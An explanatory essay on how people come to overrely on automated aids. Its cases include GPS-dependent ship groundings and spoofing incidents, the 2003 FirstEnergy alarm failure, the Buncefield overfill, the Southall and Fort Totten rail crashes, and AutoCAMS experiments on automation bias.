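Many ships now use an electronic chart display and information system, or ECDIS, which shows the ship's position on a digital chart. It saves officers from copying coordinates by hand, but the position usually still comes from GPS.

A ship that knows its correct position can still run aground if its planned route is unsafe. The Australian Border Force cutter Roebuck Bay struck Henry Reef, in the Great Barrier Reef, on 30 September 2017. According to the preliminary findings in *Grounding of ABFC Roebuck Bay, on Henry Reef, Queensland*, by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, the ship was about 15 metres from its planned track, well within the permitted 100. The GPS, depth sounder and radar all appeared to be working normally, and the reef was on the chart. The crew needed to check the plan against the chart, because comparing the GPS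 with another receiver would only have confirmed that the ship was following the plan.

The officers had completed the required ECDIS training, but Naval Today's *ATSB* reports that the final investigation found problems with the effectiveness of that training and with the ECDIS software. The accident is therefore a poor example of simple overreliance, since people who have not learned to use a display properly may look at it carefully and still miss a danger.

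In another Australian case, the crew of the Trinity Bay entered a new route in an electronic chart system but did not mark it on the paper charts, which were the ship's primary means of navigation. As a result, they did not identify the dangers along the route, according to investigators' findings quoted by Marine Link. The ship's operator later removed the electronic system.

The closest parallel to the Royal Majesty came 27 years later. At about 3:11 a.m. on 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar passed less than 200 metres from Bond Reef, in the Great Barrier Reef, where ships normally keep about 1,500 metres away. According to the ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024), the pilot, a local navigator guiding the ship, suddenly noticed that a light on the reef was red and ordered a change of course. An electronic alert followed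 almost immediately.

One of the ship's three GPS units had begun giving a wrong position, probably because of an antenna fault. According to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, the false position appeared on the ECDIS, the radars and the ship's tracking broadcasts. The pilot and crew were relying on GPS alone. The pilot carried a portable navigation unit but had not set it up to work independently of the ship's sensors.

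The light shows different colours in different directions, so red warned the pilot of danger whatever the displays indicated. The red lights off Nantucket were harder to interpret because the second officer would have had to work out what they were.

A traffic service operator ashore saw an unusual grounding alert for the Rosco Poplar but dismissed it as an error and did not warn the ship in time. The controller handling Flight 401 had similarly doubted a correct altitude reading.

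### Jamming and spoofing

A loose cable or faulty antenna affects one ship, but interference can mislead every ship in an area. *Jamming* drowns out satellite signals with radio noise so that receivers cannot calculate a position. *Spoofing* sends false signals that make them calculate a wrong one. The two often occur together. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming first makes a receiver lose the real satellites. The receiver then searches for new signals and may lock on to the false ones, which are stronger.

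Military forces use both methods to disrupt drones and missiles, and merchant ships nearby are affected too. Interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, within a day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, according to the maritime data company Windward (cited in Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Some ships appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Another company, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted 655 affected vessels up to 3 March, so the totals depend on how each company defines an incident.

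Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), partly to avoid collisions. These positions normally come from GPS, so AIS is not the independent check that officers might expect, and interference may make other ships appear in the wrong place too. Radar still shows where those ships are relative to the officer's own.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. Many accounts blame spoofing, but the public evidence for this comes mainly from ship-tracking data.

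The grounding is certain, and the ship's AIS data were clearly wrong. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports large jumps in the ship's reported position beforehand, including one that put it about 80 km inland. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025) quotes a shipping analyst who linked the erratic track to interference in the area that a British maritime security agency had reported in the preceding days.

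Whether the interference caused the grounding is less certain. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that Windward called spoofing the likely cause. Two days later, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the tracking company Pole Star Global had concluded more firmly that false signals gave the crew inaccurate positions. Pole Star called this jamming, although false signals are normally called spoofing. The shipping company, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS covered the accident, and BIMCO, an international shipowners' association, wrote that the ship had "allegedly" grounded after spoofing.

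*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) provides the most systematic evidence. It searched AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels for groups of ships that appeared to move in physically impossible ways at the same time. It found 31 persistent trouble spots, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. One was in the Red Sea, and the paper attributes the grounding to spoofing there. But its data run only from late November 2024 to early February 2025, ending three months before the accident. The data show that spoofing was already happening in the region, which makes it a more plausible cause, but they do not show what happened on the ship.

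Even if the ship received false signals, its officers may not have relied too heavily on GPS. Officers who saw their position jump 80 km inland would have known that GPS was wrong. They may then have run aground because they could not navigate well enough by other means. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, written by a researcher who studies maritime systems, suggests something like this when it describes the crew as disoriented by the jumps. Alternatively, the receiver may have settled on a believable false position that the officers followed. AIS data alone cannot show which happened. Investigators would need the ship's own recordings, and would also need to know which positions the officers used and whether they looked at radar, the depth sounder or the shore.

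### Navigating when GPS is wrong

Most ships affected by interference do not run aground. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, radioed the traffic service that they had lost GPS. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Visibility was good, and all the affected ships reached port safely, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026). A GPS test was the likely cause. The worst jumps in the reported data lasted only a few minutes, so the incident only mildly tested the crews' ability to cope. It does, however, show how quickly officers can recognise an obvious failure.

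Faragher counted two groundings and one collision caused by satellite interference in 2025, costing about $100 million in total, according to Yachting Monthly. Windward recorded an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. If the daily average in 2025 was only a tenth of that, there was roughly one known accident for every 60,000 incidents. The risk is presumably much higher than average for a ship near a reef at night, and the accident count excludes near misses.

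A second GPS receiver with its own antenna would have exposed the error caused by the Royal Majesty's broken antenna. It may not expose spoofing, because false signals strong enough to give one receiver a false position may well do the same to the other. Two sources of evidence can therefore be independent for one kind of failure but not for another.

The Royal Majesty's position alarm could not detect a complete loss of satellites, but it should detect a sudden false jump, because the GPS position would no longer match the autopilot's dead reckoning. It might miss a false position that drifted slowly away from the true one, since the autopilot restarted its own estimate from each GPS position it accepted. Faragher has mentioned speculation that Iran sometimes used spoofing to make crews believe they were still outside Iranian waters. For this to work, the false position would have to look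 believable.

On 1 October 2026, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise finding their position by radar, landmarks, the stars and dead reckoning, according to PortNews. Errors in dead reckoning build up, as they did on the Royal Majesty, but an officer who knows that a position is an estimate can allow for the error and look for a landmark to correct it.

Later that month the Japanese ship classification society ClassNK extended its safety guidelines to cover ships with equipment that detects jamming and spoofing and warns the crew. Such equipment could reveal a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. But a crew that takes the absence of a warning as proof that the ship's position is correct would be repeating the mistake made on the Royal Majesty. Controllers ashore have made the same mistake with their own alarms.

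## Railways and control rooms, 1997–2009: when no alarm was taken to mean no danger

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, ran its high-voltage lines from a control room where a computer program sounded an alarm and made a log entry whenever equipment switched off or went outside its limits. At about 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the program stopped doing both. Two hours later, a power failure spread from northern Ohio and cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to CBS News.

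The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that the program had stalled while processing an alarm. Nothing on the operators' screens showed this. Measurements from the grid kept arriving, and BTW Media points out that much of the data was valid, so an operator who looked for a dead line could still have found one. But the operators did not know they had to look, and they kept working as if the program would alert them to any trouble.

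Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's main lines touched trees and switched off. No alarm sounded for any of them, but the operators got other evidence that something was wrong, much of it by telephone.

| Time | Evidence | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2:14 p.m. | No new alarms or log entries | Nobody in the control room remarked on it |
| 2:32 p.m. | The neighbouring company AEP phoned about a shared line that had switched off and on again | FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it |
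| 2:41 to 2:54 p.m. | The computer running the alarm program failed, then its backup | Automatic messages went to computer staff, not to the operators |
| 3:19 p.m. | AEP phoned again, after confirming the event with equipment at the site | The operator answered that there had been no alarm, so there was no problem to see |
| 3:36 p.m. | The regional grid manager phoned about a line that would overload if another one failed | The other line had already failed, four minutes earlier |
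| About 3:41 p.m. | The control room lights flickered | The operators began to suspect their computers |

Fox News (2015) reports that the regional manager, the Midwest ISO, made three calls to FirstEnergy in the hour before the outages spread. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reports that the operators discovered the problem when the lights flickered, 87 minutes after the alarms stopped.

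The conversation at 3:19 p.m. is the clearest case of overreliance in the record. The operator had a report from another company, whose instruments did not depend on FirstEnergy's computers, and set it aside because the alarm program had shown no alarm. That reasoning would have been sound if the program had been working, but the call was itself evidence that it might not be, since a confirmed event with no alarm meant that one of the two companies had a fault in its monitoring.

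### How long a silence should last

An operator can also take a long silence as a sign that the alarm system may have failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a control room's alarms arrive at random, averaging one every ten minutes. The chance of a quiet half-hour is about 1 in 20, which is unremarkable. The chance of a quiet hour is about 1 in 400, and of 87 quiet minutes about 1 in 6,000. On a hot afternoon with lines failing, alarms should have come faster than usual, so a long silence was even less likely if the system was working.

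Few people would make this calculation while doing other work, and the Amsterdam crew had shown how easy it is not to notice when something fails to happen. A computer can easily detect a missing signal, though. A second program can check every minute for a test signal from the alarm program and sound its own alarm if none arrives.

The computer staff missed a chance to find the fault when they restarted the failed machine at 3:08 p.m. Their diagnostics showed that all its programs were running, including the one for alarms, but that program was still stuck. The staff did not ask the operators whether any alarms were coming through. Their check showed only that the program was running, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island had shown only that the control system had sent a command.

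The Midwest ISO monitored the grid across several states with its own software, so it should have provided an independent check. But inaccurate data made its main monitoring program ineffective from 12:15 p.m., and the analyst who corrected the problem forgot to switch the program's automatic runs back on. For much of the afternoon, both the company and the organisation overseeing it lacked a tool that each normally relied on.

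### Would a working alarm have prevented the blackout?

FirstEnergy's chairman, Peter Burg, told Congress that the grid was still stable after the company's lines had failed and that the later trouble was beyond the operators' control, according to the Associated Press' *Blackout was beyond control of operators, FirstEnergy says*. But Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the federal energy regulator, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that the company could have kept the failure local by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Ohio.

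The wider collapse began at 4:06 p.m., when another large line switched off, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American body that sets standards for the grid. Over the next eight minutes, more than 500 generating units and 400 lines shut down, most of them in the last 12 seconds. Burg was right that nobody could have stopped it by then, but the first line had failed an hour earlier, and a working alarm would have given the operators that hour to respond.

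The operators might not have used it well. Disconnecting 1,500 megawatts means deliberately cutting off a great many customers, which is a hard decision while the system still looks stable. NERC found that some grid operators had not been adequately trained to recognise and handle emergencies, and asked for at least five days of drills and training a year, with realistic simulations. The official investigation also faulted FirstEnergy for failing to trim trees and for not understanding the weaknesses of its own system. The dead alarm explains why the operators "took no action", as the investigation put it (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*), but not why losing three lines could endanger such a large area.

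### Buncefield: a tank that filled without its level rising

Unlike the operators at FirstEnergy, who had no known reason to doubt their alarms, staff at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, had plenty of reasons to doubt theirs.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to the depot's Tank 912. A gauge showed the petrol level in the control room, with three alarms set at increasing heights. A separate switch above them was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves if the petrol rose too far. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account by the two British agencies that jointly regulate such sites, describes how the gauge and the switch both failed.

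At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the display showed a constant level while the tank went on filling. The three alarms used the same reading, which stayed below their trigger levels, so they could not sound. The separate switch did not work either. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and it formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Drivers waiting to load their tankers noticed the cloud and told the staff, and somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m. The alarm started a water pump, which probably made the spark that set off the explosion.

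More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, probably because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

### The check that needed no gauge

Petrol was entering the tank at about 550 cubic metres an hour, so the level should have kept rising. After an hour of constant readings, 550 cubic metres were unaccounted for. The missing volume had grown to about 1,240 cubic metres by 5:20 a.m. and nearly 1,400 by 5:37 a.m., almost a quarter of the tank's capacity. These figures are probably a little low, since the flow increased to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

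The only innocent explanation for a constant level was that staff were filling road tankers from the tank as fast as the pipeline refilled it. That would have taken about 14 large tankers an hour, each holding roughly 40 cubic metres, all drawing from the same tank for two and a half hours in the middle of the night.

So a supervisor who knew that the pipeline was feeding Tank 912, and who checked its level twice half an hour apart, could have worked out that the gauge was wrong, even without an accurate flow rate. But the Competent Authority's account shows that the depot had made both conditions hard to meet.

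Three pipelines served the depot. The supervisors controlled one, the Finaline, from their own control room. Staff elsewhere ran the other two, including the one feeding Tank 912, and the supervisors had no display showing whether those lines were running or how fast. Nobody told them about the increase in flow to 900 cubic metres an hour. There is also evidence that they were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank, because two large batches of unleaded petrol were arriving at once and the handover between shifts had been poor. A supervisor who thought the petrol was going into another tank would have expected the level in Tank 912 to stay constant.

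Checking a tank's level also took some effort, because one screen served all the tanks and could fully display only one at a time, with the others stacked in windows behind it. On the night of the accident, Tank 912's window was at or near the back of the stack.

The increase in flow shows why guessing was dangerous. A tank with room for another 1,000 cubic metres takes about an hour and 50 minutes to fill at 550 cubic metres an hour, but only an hour and seven minutes at 900. A supervisor who had correctly calculated the finishing time from the lower rate would have stopped the flow about 40 minutes too late.

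### Did the supervisors trust their alarms?

According to the Competent Authority, the overfilling went unnoticed because supervisors were "working to alarms", meaning that they let a tank fill until an alarm prompted them to act. Each of the eight supervisors did this differently. Some let the level pass the "high" alarm and, less often, when storage space was short, let it reach or pass the "high-high" alarm. The alarms had become the usual way of deciding when to stop filling, which clearly answers Wiener and Curry's question about when a warning becomes the primary device.

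The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times between 31 August, when the tank came back from maintenance, and the day of the accident, or about once a week, so the usual explanation for such a habit, that the aid has always worked, does not apply here. Supervisors often freed the gauge themselves by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it, but its staff never established why the gauge stuck.

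The supervisors had also brought a small alarm clock into the control room. They used it mainly to track batches of fuel along the Finaline, but sometimes as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. One supervisor asked for a second high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

This is poor evidence that the supervisors believed whatever the screen showed, but it is still compatible with overreliance, given Wickens's distinction between trust and dependence. Someone can distrust a gauge and depend on it anyway, because the job provides nothing better and the next tank already needs attention. The alarm clock was an attempt at independent evidence, but setting it correctly required the flow rate, which the supervisors didn't have for this pipeline.

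The people on duty may also not have realised that the gauge had failed as many as 14 times. Eight supervisors worked in shifts, and nobody entered this gauge's failures in the site's electronic defect log. If only one supervisor noticed each failure, each supervisor would have seen about two on average in over three months, and the gauge had started working again after every failure. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

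Supervisors relied on the alarms more than such a gauge justified, but they had tried to reduce that reliance and had asked for help. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than that the staff were complacent. The depot's managers and the companies behind them, not the supervisors, had the power to replace the gauge or provide a flow display.

Working conditions also made careful monitoring less likely. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors worked five 12-hour shifts in a row with no fixed breaks, and with overtime they sometimes reached 84 hours in a week. They contributed to this by resisting the appointment of another colleague, which would have cost them overtime pay.

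### A test that switched off the switch

The separate high-level switch on Tank 912 had been in place since 1 July 2004. Raising its test lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. The tester was then supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped below the horizontal, the switch could not work. The switch had this low position only because its manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold it for detecting nearly empty tanks.

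TAV did not explain that the padlock kept the switch working. Motherwell, which installed the switch, seems to have thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, and left it off. None of the depot's staff knew they needed it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the disabled position after a test, or fall into that position.

The tests gave correct results, since the alarm did sound when the tester raised the lever. They showed that the switch worked at that moment, but testing it could leave it disabled until the next test. More frequent testing would have helped with the takeoff warnings at Madrid, but not here. A tester could have found the fault only by looking at the lever afterwards and knowing what its position meant.

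The Competent Authority describes how the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often disabled. Anyone who knew about only one of these weaknesses could feel reasonably safe relying on the other device. The supervisor who asked for a second switch evidently thought the switch was the dependable one.

A third device, a red button on the tank screens marked as an emergency stop, also did nothing. It should have closed the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Some of the supervisors did not know that, and the contractor never tested the button.

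### What the managers did not check

The companies had tolerated failed protection before. By the first week of April 2004, depot staff knew that the previous high-level switch on Tank 912 was out of order, but they kept using the tank for about three months until the replacement arrived. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank next to it, had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

Auditors who visited the depot checked whether it had safety systems on paper, but not whether anyone used them. The safety report required by law, which a contractor had written, described practices that did not exist. The board of Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the joint venture legally responsible for the site, never examined the report. The board met twice a year, and the joint venture had no employees of its own; the oil company Total ran the depot day to day.

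Organisations, like people, can make omission errors. The managers at Buncefield received no reports of a serious problem and assumed there was none, although the fault log where such problems should have been recorded was hardly used. The judge who sentenced five companies in 2010 spoke of "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". Total was fined £2.6 million, Hertfordshire Oil Storage £1.45 million and Motherwell £1,000.

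### Southall: driving without the horn

On 19 September 1997, eight years before Buncefield, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died and 139 were injured. The accident raised the question of what an employer should do when it knows that a safety aid is out of order.

Most British trains had the Automatic Warning System, or AWS. Equipment in the cab used a magnet between the rails, a short distance before each signal, to detect whether the signal was green. If it was, a bell sounded. If the signal showed caution or danger, a horn sounded, and the driver had to press a button within a few seconds or the brakes came on. Pressing the button turned a small disc in the cab yellow and black, as a reminder that the driver had cancelled a warning.

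The system had developed a fault in this train's leading cab, and staff had isolated it, or switched it off, so that it could not apply the brakes. The driver knew this. He passed two signals warning him to slow down, the first showing two yellow lights and the second showing one, and braked only when he saw the red signal, too late to stop.

The failure had been announced, and the signals themselves were still working and in plain view, so there was independent evidence to check. People usually cope better with a missing aid than with a wrong one, but not necessarily as well as people who never had one. A driver who has heard a bell or a horn before every signal for years may have learned to look up at the sound, and that habit remains when the equipment is switched off. At 125 miles an hour a train covers a mile in about 29 seconds, so a driver can miss a signal during a brief lapse in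 attention.

It is impossible to prove from one journey whether this happened at Southall. Drivers had passed red signals with the system working, partly because they could press the button out of habit, and a driver can lose concentration for reasons unrelated to a missing horn. A fair test would compare drivers used to the system with drivers who have always worked without it, on the same line and with the equipment off for both groups.

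The public inquiry led by the lawyer John Uff, which reported in 2000, put the driver's failure to respond to the two caution signals first among the causes. It also blamed the train company, Great Western Trains, for its maintenance, and Railtrack, which owned the tracks, for having no rule against running a high-speed train normally with its warning system isolated. A court had already fined Great Western £1.5 million.

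The rules had treated the warning system as an extra, as if a train without it were as safe as trains had been before its invention. This repeats the mistake of applying an unaided person's error rate to someone who is used to an aid. Once a railway has trained its drivers with an aid and set its speeds and timetables accordingly, a driver who loses the aid is less reliable than drivers were before it was introduced. An employer can allow for that by slowing the train, putting a second person in the cab or taking the train out of service.

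The train also carried a more powerful system, Automatic Train Protection, but that was switched off too. The system calculates whether a train is going too fast to stop at the next red signal and applies the brakes if it is.

### Fort Totten: a train that vanished

Drivers on the Washington Metro had no lineside signals of that kind between stations. Computers kept the trains apart, and during busy periods they also drove them. On 22 June 2009 an automatically driven train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing eight passengers and the driver of the moving train.

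The computers located trains with *track circuits*. Equipment at one end of a section of track sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver, which then reports that the section is occupied. The receiver also loses the signal if a wire breaks or the power fails, and it reports a train that isn't there. Most faults therefore cause delays instead of collisions, which is what Bainbridge meant by failing obviously.

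The circuit near Fort Totten failed in a way that this principle did not cover. A fault in its electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver by another route and looked like the genuine one, so the receiver indicated that the section was empty even when a train was in it. The control system no longer detected the stationary train and kept commanding the train behind it to proceed.

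The driver's only independent evidence was the view through the windscreen. The speed command on the console came from the faulty system, so checking it would have repeated the error. The NTSB's investigators found that the driver applied the emergency brake once the stopped train came into view, but did not have enough distance left to stop. The driver skipped no earlier check, because none was available. Calling the driver over-reliant would therefore mean only that the driver did the job as the employer had designed it.

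The people who could have found the fault worked in maintenance and management. In 2005, the Metro nearly had a collision near its Rosslyn station after another track circuit stopped detecting trains. Its engineers then devised a better test. A technician lays a metal connection across the rails to stand in for a train's axles, at more than one point along the section, and checks whether the circuit detects it. The NTSB concluded that this test would have identified the faulty circuit at Fort Totten before the accident. But the Metro had not made the test routine across the system, and some technicians who should have been using it did not know about it.

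Staff had five days to find the fault, which appeared after a crew replaced a component of the circuit on 17 June. After that, trains regularly disappeared from the control system as they crossed that section. This did no harm as long as the trains kept moving, because they reappeared in the next section. The train that was hit on 22 June happened to stop with its whole length inside the faulty section.

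In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named both the equipment failure and the Metro's failure to adopt the test. It listed the Metro's lack of a safety culture among the contributing factors, along with weak oversight by its board and by outside bodies. The NTSB did not fault anyone for failing to look out of the window, whereas in the Royal Majesty case it had named the officers' overreliance first.

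These inquiries make it harder to explain overreliance as fading attention among operators. That explanation fits FirstEnergy's operators fairly well, the supervisors at Buncefield in part, and the driver at Fort Totten not at all. But the Metro as an organisation had behaved much as a complacent operator does. It had an aid that nearly always worked and a way to check it, and it let the check lapse.

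### Independent automatic shut-offs

The main technical remedy after Buncefield was overfill protection that works automatically and separately from the gauge staff use in normal operation, so that preventing a spill does not require them to notice a failed gauge or a silent alarm. A US inquiry into the March 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery had already called for such protection and advised that it should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. The Competent Authority repeated the advice, and regulators, companies and trade unions agreed on improved standards for British sites that store large amounts of petrol.

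NERC reached a similar view of the power grid. Its investigators thought that equipment to disconnect customers automatically when the voltage fell too low would very probably have confined the 2003 blackout to the Cleveland–Akron area. Such equipment works even if no one in the control room knows what is happening, and it can act within the seconds that a collapse may take.

Automatic protection can also make a failure worse. The blackout spread partly through relays, devices that switch off a line when they detect a fault on it. Many were set with too little margin, so they reacted to heavy current and low voltage as though the line had a short circuit. NERC judged that the lines could have carried the extra load for the short time involved. When a relay switched off its line to protect it, more current flowed through the others.

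A pipeline shut-off is simpler, because stopping a delivery is nearly always safe for the tank. But Tank 912 already had one, and it failed because nobody at the depot understood it well enough to keep it working. Making protection automatic therefore means relying on the technician who tests the switch instead of the supervisor who watches the level. The technician may visit once a year and sees nothing unusual in a switch that never operates.

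Supervisors may also come to use the shut-off as a convenient way to end deliveries, as those at Buncefield had used their alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a switch fails silently once in 20 years on average and that a technician tests it every year. Each failure lasts six months on average before a test reveals it, so the switch is dead about one-fortieth of the time. If supervisors stop nearly every delivery themselves and the fuel reaches the switch only once in ten years, the tank will overflow about once in 400 years. If they let the switch end deliveries several times a month, almost every failure will cause an overflow before the next test, and the tank will overflow about once in 20 years.

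The shut-off gives one-twentieth of the protection in the second case, although the equipment and tests are the same. To prevent this, a company has to count how often tanks reach the switch and treat each time as a failure of the normal controls, even when the shut-off prevents a spill. At Buncefield, nobody kept such a record when supervisors let the level go past the high alarms.

Design can remove some of the burden on people. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge software could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not match the deliveries going into it. Without that alarm, a supervisor would have had to work out the mismatch in the early hours of the morning, without a flow rate. TAV made a simpler change after the accident, adding a pin to the switch so that the lever could no longer drop below the horizontal. The switch would then keep working even if another technician mistook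 the padlock for a guard against tampering.

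## Measuring which checks people skip, 2000–2026

After Buncefield and the Ohio blackout, investigators had to work out from logs, recordings and interviews what people in the control rooms had looked at. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology instead used a simulated control room that recorded what participants looked at as they worked. The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a space capsule's life-support system, which automatically regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something such as a valve or sensor breaks. The participant must then find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes.

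In AutoCAMS, an aid announces each fault and names its cause. Participants must click on the readings needed to check this diagnosis, and each reading then stays visible for ten seconds. The computer therefore records every reading they open before ordering a repair. Checking the diagnosis takes two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for harder ones. For the hardest faults, participants must also try two control actions and see what happens. In Parasuraman's gauge experiments, people became complacent only when they had other work. AutoCAMS participants also have other work, since they must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random.

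### Opening the right readings and still getting it wrong

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report two experiments with AutoCAMS. In one, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose and repair every fault by hand and passed a test on the procedures. The researchers then gave 42 of them the aid, warned them that it was very reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row over two hours, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

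While the aid was right, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall over the two hours. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, which Manzey and colleagues consider a sensible way to save effort. Yet when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 (43%) ordered the wrong repair it proposed. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

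Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to expose the mistake, so a supervisor who looked only at the record of their clicks would have thought them careful. The students who caught the mistake slowed down over each reading, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The researchers took this as a sign of "looking but not seeing", in which people perform a check without taking in the result. The timing alone cannot establish that, because people who notice a contradiction stop to think about it, so the slower pace may be a result of noticing. While the aid was right, both groups had spent the same time on each reading, so their earlier pace did not predict who would miss the mistake.

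The other experiment, with 88 students, tested what such people had taken in. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what values they had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened every necessary reading. The other five had, but only one could correctly report the values that contradicted the diagnosis, and that student could not clearly explain why they had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

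Three of the five students said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was in fact much too low. Inattention would explain why a student remembered nothing, but it does not fully explain why three remembered the value that fitted the diagnosis. They seem to have remembered what they expected to see, much as the first officer at Madrid called out a flap angle that the display did not show.

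In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) also tested a version in which the aid sometimes failed to announce faults. They gave 23 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the end of a 100-minute session, and 17 followed it.

| Experiment | People with the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, left out a necessary reading | Of these, opened every necessary reading |
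|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | 42 | 18 (43%) | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 88 students | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 6 | 5 |

Across the three experiments, roughly two in five of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it. Making readings easier to reach, or requiring operators to open them, would not have helped these people much.

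The share who followed the wrong diagnosis varies too widely for any single figure to represent the general risk, even among engineering students doing nearly the same task. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% followed it in another AutoCAMS experiment, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. The amount of practice probably matters. The 88 students had two training sessions before the day of the experiment, while the other participants in the table had one.

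The aid still improved diagnosis overall in these experiments. Students using it diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. Including the nineteenth fault, students averaged about 18.6 correct diagnoses out of 19 with the aid and about 17.3 without it.

### Letting people see the aid fail

The Berlin researchers warned all 88 students that the aid could be wrong, but seeing it fail had a much larger effect than the warning. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44. The students who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly in between, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0%.

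That early failure sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid. Their trust recovered slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything. A researcher relying on a trust questionnaire would have thought the effect of the failure was fading, even though the students' behaviour had not changed. This is another example of the gap between trust and dependence that Wickens describes.

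Experiencing missed alarms also had a narrow effect. Bahner and colleagues trained one group with an aid that failed to announce 2 of 10 faults, and another with an aid that announced all 10. Between faults, the first group later opened about 19 readings a minute, and the second about 14. When the aid then missed a fault, 18% of the first group failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the second. But both groups opened only about 60% of the relevant readings when checking the aid's diagnoses, and they were about equally likely to follow the one that was wrong.

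The group had found the reverse in an earlier experiment. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely when no alarm was showing. People apparently judge an aid's alarm and its diagnosis separately, so a trainer who wants operators to guard against both kinds of failure has to simulate both.

When the aid missed a second fault, 22% of the untrained group and 18% of the trained group failed to notice, so the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The untrained participants had learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training, but in a working plant the first miss may cause an accident.

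These results qualify the conclusion of the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training with failures did not eliminate the bias, but the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis fell by more than three-quarters. It is unclear whether the effect lasts, because the students faced the critical failure within about two hours of the earlier failure that had made them careful.

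### Attention as a common cause

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both forms of overreliance, complacency and automation bias, result from where people direct their attention. Someone with several jobs to do gives the least attention to the one a machine seems to have taken care of. With an alarm, the person stops looking at the gauges, and with a decision aid, the person skips some of the evidence or looks at it without thinking about it. How much attention shifts depends on the person, the workload and properties of the aid such as its reliability.

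Their account includes a feedback loop. When someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they have saved effort with no visible harm, so they become a little more likely to skip it next time. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. A better aid fails less often, so the loop runs longer before a failure interrupts it.

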